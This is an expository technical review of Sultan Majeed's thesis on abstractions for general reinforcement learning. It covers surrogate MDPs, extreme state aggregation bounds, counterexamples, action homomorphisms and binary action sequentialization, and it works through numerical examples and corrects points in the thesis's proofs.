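# Sultan Majeed's thesis on state and action abstractions for general reinforcement learning

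## The problem of scale and the thesis's framework

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to collect as much reward as they can over time. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Most of the theory assumes that the latest observation contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This assumption fails in many tasks. For example, a system that tracks a moving object needs at least two observations to estimate the object's velocity. General reinforcement learning (GRL) drops the assumption and lets the next observation and reward depend on everything that has happened so far. The theory then covers almost any task, but the agent no longer has a fixed list of situations to plan over.

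In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) asked whether such an agent can still plan with a small, fixed table of states. Majeed submitted the work as a PhD thesis at the Australian National University in August 2021, supervised by Marcus Hutter, and took most of its starting points from Hutter's earlier work. Majeed calls GRL with an added map from histories to states "abstraction reinforcement learning", and the thesis statement is that this framework is "a pathway to a scalable artificial general intelligence". This claim is much broader than the theorems, which concern whether suitable maps exist and what guarantees an agent has when it uses one. Majeed lists four conditions for a buildable general agent (scalability, specification of its goals, robustness, and assurance that people can monitor and control it) and works only on scalability. Majeed sets specification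 and assurance aside by assuming that maximizing some reward signal produces the behavior people want, and that agent and environment affect each other only through a fixed channel of actions and observations.

Several chapters adapt papers that Majeed wrote with Hutter. Chapter 7 extends "On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes" (2018). Chapter 8 comes from "Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes" (2019), which covers abstractions that group actions as well as histories. Chapter 9 adapts "Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning" (2020), which the index ML Anthology lists under AAAI 2021. Chapters 2 to 6 and chapter 10 are based on two manuscripts that were in preparation in 2021, and chapter 11 is based on a 2019 thesis by Timothy McMahon, whom Majeed supervised. A companion paper by Majeed and Hutter,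 "Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions" (2021), restates the framework in a few pages and extends some of the results.

### AIXI and what stands in its way

The reference point for all of this is AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter set out at length in 2005. AIXI considers every computable environment at once. Each environment starts with a prior weight, larger if a shorter program can generate it, and every new observation shifts weight toward the environments that predicted it well. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the weighted mixture as

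ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

where the sum runs over the environments ν, w(ν) is the prior weight, the a's are actions and the e's are percepts (an observation together with a reward). AIXI is the policy that is optimal in ξ: after each history it takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the mixture. Theorists still use this family of agents as a yardstick. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, place "Universal AI" at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

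Nobody can run AIXI, because both the agent and its prior are incomputable, as *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI is in a sense more powerful than the environments it reasons about, since no program can approximate it from below. Majeed describes existing proposals for general agents as usually either incomputable or intractable.

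Majeed also names a difficulty that gets less attention. A GRL agent's policy is a function of the whole history, which grows at every step, and what the agent has worked out about the best action now may not help it one step later. This difficulty would remain even if the agent had a perfect description of its environment. Majeed therefore fixes a single environment, μ, assumes almost nothing about it, and asks how small a table of states can be and still suffice for planning in it. The mixture ξ, as Kim and Lee define it, is itself such an environment, so a theorem that holds for every μ also applies to the planning problem inside AIXI, although it does not make ξ computable.

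### Planning over histories

A history h is the full record of percepts and actions so far, e₁a₁e₂a₂…eₙ. The environment μ(e′ | ha) gives the probability of the next percept e′ after history h and action a, and a policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action after each history. Even with only two possible percepts and two actions, there are 524,288 histories containing ten percepts and about 550 billion containing twenty. Within one run, no history occurs twice, because each is longer than the one before.

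A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. For example, chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an MDP whose state is the board position.

Majeed measures success by discounted reward, so a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃… is worth r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Kim and Lee multiply by 1−γ to keep values between 0 and 1, but Majeed does not, which matters when comparing error bounds. A plain sum of rewards may be infinite, while a long-run average ignores when reward arrives and so favors what Majeed calls "lazy" agents. Discounting also has known failures, but Majeed adopts it mainly because the discounted sum always converges.

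The optimal action value Q*(ha) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. The optimal value V*(h) is the largest of these over the available actions. They satisfy a Bellman equation, the standard recursion that splits a value into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(ha) = r(ha) + γ Σₑ′ μ(e′ | ha) V*(hae′), with V*(h) = maxₐ Q*(ha).

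Here r(ha) is the expected next reward. In an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, the corresponding equation gives 400 conditions on 400 unknown numbers, which a computer can solve quickly. Over histories, the system never closes, because the right-hand side refers to hae′, which is always longer than h, so each unknown depends on new unknowns without end. Hutter (2014) remarks in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that these are not self-consistency equations. Because histories always grow, an agent also never visits the same history twice, so it cannot learn by counting what happened on earlier visits.

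The target is an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within ε of V*(h) after every history h. Majeed also discusses weaker standards, which require near-optimality only in the limit and only along the histories that the agent produces. Under these standards, an agent that jumps into a trap on its first move counts as optimal from then on, because nothing better is available from inside the trap. The strict standard avoids this problem, but it is a standard for planning. As Majeed concedes, a learner that starts out ignorant of its environment may have to act badly for a while to learn anything about it.

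### From histories to a surrogate MDP

The framework begins with an abstraction ψ, a fixed rule that assigns every history to one of finitely many states. If ψ returned the history unchanged, the problem would be plain GRL, and if it returned only the latest percept, the problem would be standard reinforcement learning. The interesting maps lie between these two extremes. Majeed and Hutter give the example of a household robot that has spent the morning going through the kitchen cabinets. Its history is everything that happened that morning, and the shopping list is a state that summarizes it. Because ψ may use the whole history, it can do more than the usual state aggregation, which merges the states of a known MDP. For example, it can return a running count or a rounded version of the agent's beliefs about something it can't observe.

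Next comes the process that the agent sees through ψ. The probability that the next state is s′, after history h and action a, is the total probability of the percepts that lead there:

μψ(s′ | ha) = the sum of μ(e′ | ha) over all e′ with ψ(hae′) = s′.

The right-hand side still contains h. Two histories in the same state may lead to different futures, in which case the grouped process is not Markov.

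The agent goes on as if it were. To make sense of this, Majeed takes from Hutter a dispersion distribution B(h | sa), the weights with which the histories in state s are averaged when the action is a. The weights are non-negative, they sum to 1, and they are zero for any history outside s. Averaging with them gives the surrogate MDP, with transition probabilities and rewards

μ̄(s′ | sa) = Σₕ μψ(s′ | ha) B(h | sa),

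r̄(sa) = Σₕ r(ha) B(h | sa).

Suppose a state contains just two histories. After the first, action a leads to state t with probability 0.9 and earns an average reward of 0.8; after the second, the figures are 0.3 and 0.4. If B puts a quarter of the weight on the first history and three quarters on the second, the surrogate MDP has a transition probability of 0.45 and a reward of 0.5. With equal weights, both numbers become 0.6. Neither pair of numbers matches the environment after either history, and B alone determines which pair the surrogate MDP uses.

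In work on ordinary MDPs, researchers usually weight each underlying state by the long-run share of time the process spends in it. Histories never recur, so B cannot be defined this way. Instead, it spreads its weight over histories of different lengths, and it may differ between actions in the same state. One natural source of B is the agent's exploration, which brings it to some histories more often than others before it tries a given action. The agent never observes B, so Majeed looks for guarantees that hold for any B.

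The rest is routine. The surrogate MDP has finitely many states, so its Bellman equation

q*(sa) = r̄(sa) + γ Σₛ′ μ̄(s′ | sa) v*(s′), with v*(s) = maxₐ q*(sa),

does close on itself. A standard method such as value iteration starts from arbitrary numbers, applies the equation to every state and action over and over, and stops once the numbers barely change. The best action in each state is then a policy for the surrogate. To act in the real environment the agent looks up the state of its current history and takes the action listed there: π̆(h) = π*(ψ(h)), where π* is the surrogate's optimal policy. Majeed calls this step uplifting. All the agent has to store for acting is the map and one action per state.

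### When the uplifted policy can be trusted

The main question is for which maps, if any, the uplifted policy is near-optimal in the real environment. The answer is easy to derive when the grouped process is Markov, meaning that all histories in a state have the same probabilities for the next state and reward. Let δ be the largest gap between q*(sa) and Q*(ha) over all actions and all histories h in s. The gap between v* and V* is then at most δ, since the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the functions do. In the two Bellman equations, the reward terms and transition probabilities are the same, and the values that follow differ by at most δ and are multiplied by γ. Hence δ ≤ γδ, and since γ is below 1, δ must be 0. The surrogate's values are therefore exact, and its uplifted policy is optimal in the real environment.

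Hutter (2009) originally took this route in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, describing the method as a scaled-down practical version of AIXI. He proposed searching automatically for a map whose states form an MDP, and his main contribution was a score for comparing candidate maps. The score is a code length, the number of bits needed to record the states and rewards that a map produces, using the best-fitting MDP as the code. The MDP's estimated probabilities also take up bits, roughly ½ log₂ n each for n samples, or about 5 bits each at a thousand samples. The total grows if the map is too coarse, because the rewards become hard to predict, or too fine, because the MDP needs too many probabilities. The agent picks the map with the shortest total and never has to model its raw observations in full, which would be a lot of work for a robot with a camera. In an earlier thesis at the same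 university, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, Daswani tried to make agents of this type work in practice on larger problems.

However, a Markov state has to predict the next state in every respect that the map records, including those that make no difference to what the agent should do. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the number of states in such maps grows with the number of possible observations and rewards. Hutter's 2014 paper (journal version 2016) kept the surrogate MDP but dropped the requirement that the grouped process be Markov. Majeed's thesis builds on this change, which makes possible a limit on the number of states that holds for every environment.

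An example in the 2014 paper shows that the demand can't be dropped altogether. The environment has two situations, one poor and one rich, and two actions, α and β. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the next reward counts. Action α earns 1/6 in the poor situation and 1 in the rich one, more than β earns in either. The abstraction groups both situations into a single state. An agent that always chooses α ends up permanently in the poor situation and averages a reward of 1/6, while one that always chooses β spends half its time in each situation and averages 1/4. β is therefore the better action in the surrogate MDP, so the uplifted policy chooses it after every history, even though α always earns more. Hutter reports that similar examples exist for every discount factor below 1.

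The same action is best in both situations in this example, so agreement about the best action is not enough to make grouping safe. The value of that action differs, from 1/6 in one situation to 1 in the other. Hutter's remedy was to group histories only when the optimal values of all their actions nearly agree.

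## Grouping histories by the value of their actions

Majeed compares several rules for deciding which histories may share a state. The strictest is the MDP abstraction, which groups histories only if their transition probabilities and expected rewards match. A Q-uniform abstraction groups histories by the values of their actions, regardless of where those actions lead. Histories h and h′ may share a state if |Q*(ha) − Q*(h′a)| ≤ η for every action a, where η is a tolerance the designer picks. A value-uniform abstraction requires only that |V*(h) − V*(h′)| ≤ η and that both histories have the same optimal action, so the values of the other actions may differ.

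The exact forms of the rules get progressively looser. Histories with the same transitions and rewards have the same action values, and histories with the same action values have the same best action and the same V*. A looser rule merges more histories into fewer states, but if the rule is too loose, the uplifted policy is no longer reliable.

### Two states that are not Markov

Majeed reuses a small example from Hutter that shows how much the Q-uniform rule can merge. It has four observations and one action, and the latest observation determines the reward and the probabilities of the next observation.

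| Latest observation | Next observation | Reward | Reward at γ = 0.9 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 or 10, equally likely | (γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.237 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 00 or 11, equally likely | (1+γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.763 | 1 |
| 11 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The abstraction keeps only the last digit of each observation. The chance of staying in state 0 is 1/2 from observation 00 but 0 from observation 10, so the states are not Markov. An exact MDP abstraction could not merge any of the four observations, because their rewards all differ.

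The values do agree within each state. They are γ/(1−γ²) in state 0 and 1/(1−γ²) in state 1, or about 4.74 and 5.26 with γ = 0.9. In state 0, observation 10 gives no reward but always leads to state 1, which has the higher value. Observation 00 leads there only half the time, and its reward of 0.237 exactly makes up for the difference.

Now build the surrogate MDP. Let w be the weight that the dispersion distribution gives to 00 within state 0, and u the weight that it gives to 01 within state 1. The Bellman equations are

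v(0) = w(γ/2)/(1+γ) + γ[(w/2)v(0) + (1 − w/2)v(1)],

v(1) = 1 − u(γ/2)/(1+γ) + γ[(u/2)v(1) + (1 − u/2)v(0)].

For any weights w and u, the surrogate's values are v(0) = γ/(1−γ²) and v(1) = 1/(1−γ²). These differ by 1/(1+γ), so in the equation for v(0), w adds w(γ/2)/(1+γ) through the reward and subtracts the same amount through the transitions, leaving v(0) = γv(1). In the equation for v(1), u cancels in the same way and leaves v(1) = 1 + γv(0). Both equations hold for these values, and a Bellman equation with γ below 1 has only one solution. The surrogate's rewards and transitions can still vary a lot with the weights. With w = 1, state 0 gives a reward of 0.237 and the process stays there half the time, while with w = 0 it gives no reward and the process always leaves.

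This example has no decisions, but Majeed adds one in which the agent has to enter the right one of two keys. The environment accepts the right key with a probability equal to the share of keys accepted so far, or a small minimum if that share is lower. This probability depends on the whole history, and no finite set of hidden states can reproduce it. The state records only whether the agent has had zero, one, or at least two rejections since the last accepted key. However, the reward for the right key changes with the probability of acceptance, so that entering it is always worth 3, 1 and 0 in these three states, respectively.

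Both examples rely on rewards chosen to cancel the differences in transitions exactly. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence in a natural task, so the approximate version of the rule matters more.

### How errors compound

Suppose that the action values within each state agree only to within η. As before, let δ be the largest gap between the surrogate's q*(sa) and the true Q*(ha). The average of Q* over the histories in a state, weighted by B, is computed from the same rewards and transitions as q*(sa). The two differ only in their discounted future values, so they lie within γδ of each other. The average also lies within η of Q*(ha) for each history in the state. Hence δ ≤ γδ + η, which gives δ ≤ η/(1−γ). This bound holds for any B.

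The policy adds errors of its own. The surrogate may overrate one action by δ and underrate the truly best one by δ, so a single choice can cost up to 2δ, or 2η/(1−γ). An agent that follows the uplifted policy may pay this cost at every step. The discounted sum of these costs is at most

2η/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.01 in the values, a loss of up to 0.02 from a single choice, and a loss of up to 0.2 from the whole policy. The limit on the policy's loss is 200 times the tolerance, and at γ = 0.99 it is 20,000 times the tolerance.

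### A limit on the number of states for every environment

Extreme state aggregation (ESA) uses this bound to construct a map from histories to states. It rounds the optimal value of each action after the current history to a grid of width η, and uses the list of A rounded values as the state, where A is the number of actions. The optimal value of any given action therefore differs by at most η between histories in the same state.

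Majeed states the resulting theorem, which comes from Hutter, with a grid of width ε(1−γ)²/3. For every environment and every dispersion distribution, the uplifted policy is ε-optimal, and the number of states is at most

(3/(ε(1−γ)³))^A.

Action values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so a grid of width ε(1−γ)²/3 divides them into 3/(ε(1−γ)³) bins. Each state specifies one bin for each of the A actions, which gives (3/(ε(1−γ)³))^A states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, there are 3,000 bins of width 0.0033. That makes 9 million states for two actions and about 8×10¹³ for four.

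The formula does not include the number of observations, so a robot with a million-pixel camera gets the same limit as one with a single light sensor if both have the same number of actions. MDP abstractions have no such limit. The limit is for the worst case, and the four-observation example needs only two states.

The number of states required grows with the number of actions and with how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, limiting the loss to a tenth of the maximum requires 300,000 bins per action, or 9×10¹⁰ states for two actions. The theorem is also only an existence result, since the map is defined from Q*, which the agent does not know.

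Majeed prints the constant as 3 here but as 2 in a restatement in chapter 9. Both are valid. In Hutter's proof, the error bound requires only a grid of width ε(1−γ)²/2, or 2,000 bins in the example. His rounding needs one more bin for the end of the range, and he covered it by raising the 2 in the formula to 3. Majeed and Hutter point out that leaving out one grid point brings the constant back to 2. With a constant of 2, the example needs 4 million states for two actions and 1.6×10¹³ for four.

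### Why the best action and its value are not enough

The exponent A comes from recording the value of every action. A value-uniform abstraction records only one rounded value and the best action, so its number of states grows in proportion to A. If 3,000 bins were enough, a problem with four actions would need 12,000 states instead of 8×10¹³.

Hutter proved that for any value-uniform abstraction, the surrogate's value v* lies within 3η/(1−γ)² of the true V*, and that if η is 0, the uplifted policy is also optimal. In 2014 he left open whether the policy stays near-optimal when η is small but not zero. He noted that, with high probability, the surrogate's preferred action could not be much worse than the best one, but that rare histories might invalidate the argument.

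Majeed and Hutter credit the researcher Jan Leike with a counterexample, which became Theorem 10 of the journal version, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016). It shows that for any discount factor and any number C, there is an environment, a value-uniform abstraction and a dispersion distribution for which the uplifted policy loses at least C after some history. A loss above 1/(1−γ) requires rewards outside the usual range of 0 to 1. Shrinking the rewards to fit that range shrinks both the loss and η by the same factor, so no guarantee proportional to η can hold even with bounded rewards.

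In a made-up example, two histories, h₁ and h₂, share a state, and the next action is the last that can earn a reward.

| | Action α earns | Action β earns |
|---|---|---|
| After h₁ | 0.90 | 0 |
| After h₂ | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The best action is α after both histories, and their optimal values differ by only 0.02. Suppose that B puts 90% of its weight for α on h₁ and 99.5% of its weight for β on h₂. An agent could produce such weights by trying β almost only after h₂. In the surrogate, α then has a value of 0.902 and β about 0.905, so the uplifted policy chooses β. This choice loses 0.01 in value after h₂ and 0.90 after h₁. Hutter's bound on the values does not rule out this loss, because the surrogate's value for the state, 0.905, is nearly right for both histories. With more lopsided weights, the loss would still be 0.90 even if the gap between the optimal values were far smaller than 0.02.

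### Rescuing value-uniform grouping on average

In chapter 11, Majeed asks whether value-uniform grouping might still work on average. The question is motivated by Hutter's bound on how far the value of the surrogate's optimal action falls short of V*. This shortfall, averaged with the weights B, is at most 3η/(1−γ)². Histories with a large shortfall must therefore have small weights, and they may also occur rarely.

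Majeed states this as two conjectures. Under Conjecture 11.4, in every state the loss of the uplifted policy, averaged over histories with the weights B, is at most a constant times η/(1−γ)^c for some power c. Conjecture 11.5 covers environments that are themselves finite MDPs, and its loss is an average over the underlying states, weighted by the share of time the uplifted policy spends in each.

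The experiments use random MDPs. Values drawn at random are almost never close enough for states to be merged, so Majeed follows a method by Johnston that first draws values for the merged states and then adds worse actions. Each MDP has 64 states and two actions, with up to four possible next states after each action. A tiny extra probability on every transition makes every state reachable. Majeed merges the states, builds B from the long-run behavior of an agent that always repeats the same action, solves the surrogate, and measures the loss of the uplifted policy.

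To test Conjecture 11.4, Majeed generated 1,000 MDPs with different settings, replacing any in which the uplifted policy was optimal. If losses were large only in rare states, the size of the loss should correlate with rarity, which he measures as −log₂ of the share of time spent in a state. "Noise" in the table controls how far the values within a group may differ, and the aggregation factor is the average number of states per group.

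| Setting | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 | 0.0088 | 0.026 |
| Noise 5 | 0.0022 | 0.575 |
| Noise 10 | 0.0041 | 0.295 |
| Noise 15 | −0.0020 | 0.609 |
| Noise 20 | −0.0054 | 0.172 |
| Aggregation factor 2 | 0.0058 | 0.144 |
| Aggregation factor 4 | 0.0055 | 0.161 |
| Aggregation factor 16 | 0.0046 | 0.244 |
| Aggregation factor 32 | 0.0050 | 0.210 |

The noise runs use an aggregation factor of 4. For the aggregation runs, the noise is listed as 5 in the text but 1 in the caption. All the correlations are practically zero. Even the one with a p-value below 0.05 explains less than 0.01% of the variation in losses. Majeed concludes that Conjecture 11.4 is very unlikely to be true.

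The conclusion is right, but the correlations are weak evidence for it, because an average can have a limit without any linear relationship. The made-up example above gives a more direct argument. Suppose we add a history that always leads to h₁ and is the only history in its state. With γ = 0.9, the uplifted policy loses 0.81 from that history, however small η is. B can't reduce this loss by averaging, because the state contains no other history. Conjecture 11.4 covers every B, so it fails.

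Majeed also rejects Conjecture 11.5, with less convincing evidence. At noise 1, where values within a group differ by at most 2, average losses above 10 were common, but Majeed grants that a limit of 200 or more would allow for them. His case therefore depends on the runs with noise 0, where he again saw no limit. By Hutter's theorem, the uplifted policy is optimal when the values in each group agree exactly, so those runs cannot have met the theorem's conditions.

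In Conjecture 11.5 as worded, B also comes from the long-run behavior of the uplifted policy itself, unlike in the experiments. With that B, the conjecture appears to be true. The shortfall of at most 3η/(1−γ)² is then the policy's average loss per step, so its average total discounted loss is at most 3η/(1−γ)³. This guarantee is much weaker than ε-optimality, since the policy may still do very badly after rare histories, and an agent that is still exploring will usually have a different B.

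### Keeping the whole set of near-optimal actions

Majeed proposes a stricter rule, under which histories may share a state only if their optimal values nearly agree and they have the same set of near-optimal actions, meaning all actions within some margin of the best. In the made-up case with a margin of 0.05, β is near-optimal after h₂ but not after h₁, so the two histories go into different states.

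Majeed conjectures that, under this rule, the uplifted policy would be ε-optimal for every environment and every dispersion distribution (Conjecture 6.5). The number of states would be proportional to 2^A times some powers of 1/ε and 1/(1−γ). He reasons that an action outside the set is clearly worse after every history in the state, so averaging should not make it look best. When he repeated the random-MDP experiments with this rule, every surrogate led to an optimal policy. The looser rule had often failed in the same kind of MDP, so the test could find failures, but it did not search for the worst possible weights.

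Majeed and Hutter supplied a proof in December 2021, four months after the thesis. Their version of the rule also requires grouped histories to share the same best action, and it sets the margin to (1+3γ)η/(1−γ), where η is the tolerance. The margin is 37η when γ = 0.9. The proof first shows that the surrogate's action values lie within 18η of the B-averages of the true ones, where Hutter's earlier bound gives 270η. An action outside the near-optimal set falls short of the best by more than 37η after every history in the state, so it also does so on average, whatever the weights. The surrogate's value may be up to 18η too high for that action and up to 18η too low for the best one, and the optimal values within the state may differ by up to η. These errors total at most 37η, which is not enough to make the bad action look best. The uplifted policy therefore picks only actions within 37η of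 the best, and repeating such choices loses at most 370η of value in total.

Each state now consists of a rounded value, a best action, and a yes or no for each of the other actions. This gives at most

(1+3γ) · A · 2^(A−1) / (ε(1−γ)³)

states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 14,800 for two actions and 118,400 for four, compared with 9 million and 8×10¹³ under ESA. The guarantee in Conjecture 6.5 therefore holds, with a count that is larger than the conjectured one by a factor of A/2 because the map also records which action is best.

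The number of states still more than doubles with every added action. With 20 actions it is about 4×10¹⁰, which is far smaller than the original bound of 3×10⁶⁹ but still far too many for a table. Any further reduction has to come from the actions themselves.

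## Reducing the number of actions

Majeed deals with large action sets in two ways. In chapter 8 he groups actions together with histories, and in chapter 9 he splits each choice among many actions into several binary choices. Only the second method gives a new limit on the number of states.

### Grouping actions along with histories

In the thesis, a homomorphism maps each history-action pair to a pair of an abstract state s and an abstract action b. There can be fewer abstract actions than real ones, and a real action can correspond to different abstract actions after different histories. The rest of the framework carries over, except that the dispersion distribution now weights history-action pairs. The agent solves the surrogate MDP for the best abstract action in each state, then takes any real action that the map assigns to that abstract action.

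Majeed requires the state to depend only on the history, so only b may depend on the action. Otherwise the same history could belong to one state if the agent is about to go up and to another if it is about to go down. The agent would then have to choose an action before it could look up its state, but it needs the state to choose the action. The argument also holds only if every abstract action in a state corresponds to at least one real action after each history in that state. Without this, the uplifted policy might pick an abstract action that the agent cannot carry out.

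The main example is a small maze adapted from Ravindran and Barto, who studied homomorphisms of ordinary MDPs. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It gets a large reward for reaching the top right corner and a small penalty for each step that doesn't reach it. The maze is nearly symmetric about the diagonal through the goal, so going up from a cell below the diagonal is like going right from its mirror image. The best move is up in one cell and right in the other, so a map that groups states by action value without also grouping actions can't merge them, whereas a homomorphism can treat the two moves as the same abstract action and needs only about half the cells.

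So far, the mirror images also have nearly the same transitions and rewards, so a Markov homomorphism would work too. Majeed then alters a cell below the diagonal. Going up from this cell leads to one with a value of 3.74, and going down leads to one with a value of 3.01. The action values are r + 3.74γ for up and r + 3.01γ for down, where r is the slightly negative reward for a step.

Now suppose we swap the two moves, so that "up" takes the agent down and "down" takes it up. To compensate, we add 0.73γ to the reward for "up" and subtract 0.73γ from the reward for "down". The value of "up" is then (r + 0.73γ) + 3.01γ = r + 3.74γ, as before. The value of "down" and the values in the rest of the maze don't change either. The altered cell now differs from its mirror image in both transitions and rewards, so no Markov homomorphism can merge the two, but their action values still match.

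Many other changes would do the same. If "up" works with probability p and otherwise takes the agent down, a reward of r + 0.73γ(1 − p) keeps the action's value fixed. If each cell below the diagonal were changed in a different way, a Markov homomorphism would need almost as many cells as the original maze, while the map based on action values would still need only half. As in the four-observation example, this saving depends on rewards that cancel the differences in transitions. Majeed expects matching transitions to be rare when rewards depend on the whole history, but does not measure how often action values match when transitions differ.

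The abstract maze has fewer cells but still has four moves. A toy example later in the chapter reduces both the observations and the actions from four to two, so the number of observation-action pairs falls from 16 to 4.

### How much the uplifted policy can lose

Theorem 8.13 covers every homomorphism in which the optimal action values of merged pairs differ by at most a tolerance η. Whatever the dispersion distribution, the uplifted policy loses at most 4η/(1−γ)² after any history. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.001, that is 0.4. The proof has three steps:

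1. Let δ be the largest gap between the surrogate's q*(sb) and the true Q*(ha). Majeed compares V*(h) with v*(s) through one representative pair from each group, which adds an error of up to η, so the two lie within δ + η of each other. The Bellman equation multiplies this gap by γ, and averaging over a group adds another η. Hence δ ≤ γ(δ + η) + η, which gives δ ≤ 2η/(1−γ).
2. As with grouped histories, a single choice can cost up to 2δ, which is now 4η/(1−γ).
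3. Repeating this cost at every step divides the limit by 1−γ once more.

The constant 4 can be reduced to 2. V*(h) and v*(s) are within δ of each other even without the representative, so the earlier argument for grouped histories also applies here and gives the same limit, 2η/(1−γ)².

The result is weaker for value-uniform homomorphisms. Theorem 8.15 requires merged histories to have optimal values within η of each other, and the average value of the real actions behind the surrogate's choice, with weights derived from B, to be within some η′ of the optimum. The surrogate's v*(s) then lies within 3(η + η′)/(1−γ)² of V*(h). The theorem guarantees something about the policy only if both tolerances are zero, in which case the best real action always belongs to the abstract action that the surrogate picks. That abstract action may also contain worse real actions, so the agent still needs to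 know which one to take. No general guarantee for the policy is possible with nonzero tolerances, because Leike's counterexample for value-uniform grouping of histories is a special case of this setting.

This result relies on Theorem 8.14, which is true, but its printed proof is flawed. The proof repeats the earlier argument for action values and never uses the condition on B. A direct argument does prove the theorem. If δ is the largest gap between the value of a history and the value of its state, then averaging the surrogate's action values over the policy gives δ ≤ γδ + η + η′, which implies the stated bound.

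Chapter 8 gives no counterpart to ESA's limit on the number of states, but one is easy to work out. If the first abstract action stands for the best real action, the second for the second best, and so on, the state can be the list of rounded values in that order. Histories whose actions have the same values in a different order then share a state. This divides ESA's limit by roughly A!, which is 24 for four actions. The exponent A remains because each state still contains a value for every action.

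### The comparison with options

A better-known way to simplify actions is to give the agent options, which are multi-step routines such as "walk to the door", each with a rule for when to stop. Majeed leaves them out because, he says, no performance guarantees for them are known and probably none exist. This was already out of date in August 2021, because Abel (2020) had proved four such guarantees in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, three for all finite MDPs and one for finite MDPs with goal states.

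Abel considers options that start anywhere in one abstract state and stop when the agent leaves it. For example, if the abstract states are the rooms of a building, each option is a way of behaving until the agent leaves the room. Suppose every abstract state has an option that loses at most κ in value compared with behaving optimally until the agent leaves, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. Then some policy that uses only these options loses at most κ/(1−γ) overall. Abel proves this by replacing optimal behavior with the option one abstract state at a time. The first replacement reduces the value by at most κ, the second by at most γκ, and so on.

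The remark in the thesis is still partly right. Abel points out that the loss isn't well defined for options in general, because the value of a state can depend on which option the agent is executing. Two of the four bounds also grow with the number of underlying states, so they are useless when the states are histories, because there are infinitely many. All four concern the best policy that the options can express, while Theorem 8.13 concerns the policy that an agent gets by solving the surrogate MDP. *Learning Abstract World Model for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) has since added a value-loss bound for planning with options in an abstract model.

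### One action as a series of binary choices

Action sequentialization removes the exponent A by having the agent choose its action one binary digit at a time. Majeed gives every action a code of d = ⌈log₂ A⌉ digits, so 1,024 actions need 10 digits each. If A is not a power of 2, some actions get more than one code. With five actions, for example, there are eight codes, and the three spare ones can all stand for the fifth action. Real-valued actions, such as the force of a motor, can be coded the same way after rounding to a fixed number of binary digits.

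A buffer sits between the agent and the environment. After each digit except the last, it repeats the latest observation and returns a reward of 0. After the last digit, it decodes the action, passes it to the environment, and returns the environment's observation and reward. One real step now takes d binary steps, so the discount factor becomes λ = γ^(1/d), which makes the discount over d steps equal to γ.

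In an ordinary MDP, this reduces the number of actions but adds states, because the agent has to keep track of the digits chosen so far. Each state becomes 2^d − 1 states, or 1,023 for 1,024 actions. But ESA's limit doesn't depend on the number of observations or histories, so the extra histories don't raise it.

The binary version also has the same best actions as the original. Suppose that the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for actions with optimal values of 5, 3, 4 and 1, and that γ = 0.81, so λ = 0.9. After a first digit of 0, the agent chooses between values of 5 and 3, and after a 1, between 4 and 1. The first digit is chosen one step earlier, so a 0 there is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and a 1 is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The agent therefore picks 0 and then 0 again, which is the code of the best action.

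By Lemma 9.7, the optimal value of choosing the i-th digit is γ^((d−i)/d) times the highest Q*(ha) among the actions whose codes begin with the digits chosen so far, including the i-th. The proof starts with the last digit, which triggers the real action and earns the real reward. The last digit of the next action comes d binary steps later, with a discount of λ^d = γ. The values of last digits therefore satisfy the same Bellman equation as Q*, and they equal Q* because that equation has only one solution. Each step back toward the first digit multiplies the value by λ.

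A policy that is near-optimal in the binary version is also near-optimal in the real environment. A policy for the digits is also a policy for the real actions, since the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its digits. The rewards are the same in both versions, but in the binary version each code takes d − 1 extra steps before its reward arrives. The value at the start of a code is thus λ^(d−1) times the real value, for the optimal policy and for any other. Losses shrink by the same factor, so a policy that loses at most λ^(d−1)ε in the binary version loses at most ε in the real environment (Theorem 9.9), and the method so far involves no approximation.

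### The new limit on the number of states

The next step is to apply ESA to the binary version. In the formula with constant 2, the number of actions becomes 2, the discount factor becomes λ, and the allowed loss becomes λ^(d−1)ε. The number of states is then at most

(2/(λ^(d−1) ε (1−λ)³))².

Each state records two rounded values, one for a next digit of 0 and one for a next digit of 1. The agent looks up a new state after every digit. To express the limit in terms of γ, Majeed shows that 1−λ is at least (1−γ)/(d+1−γ) and that λ^(d−1) is at least γ, which gives at most

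4(d+1−γ)⁶/(γ²ε²(1−γ)⁶)

states. The printed Theorem 9.11 has ⌈1−γ+log₂ A⌉ where the proof has d+1−γ. If A is a power of 2, the printed version is slightly larger than necessary. For other numbers of actions it can be slightly smaller than the proof supports. With five actions and γ = 0.99, for example, it has 3 in place of 3.01. The theorem is correct anyway, because Bernoulli's inequality gives 1−λ ≥ (1−γ)/d, so d alone would be enough.

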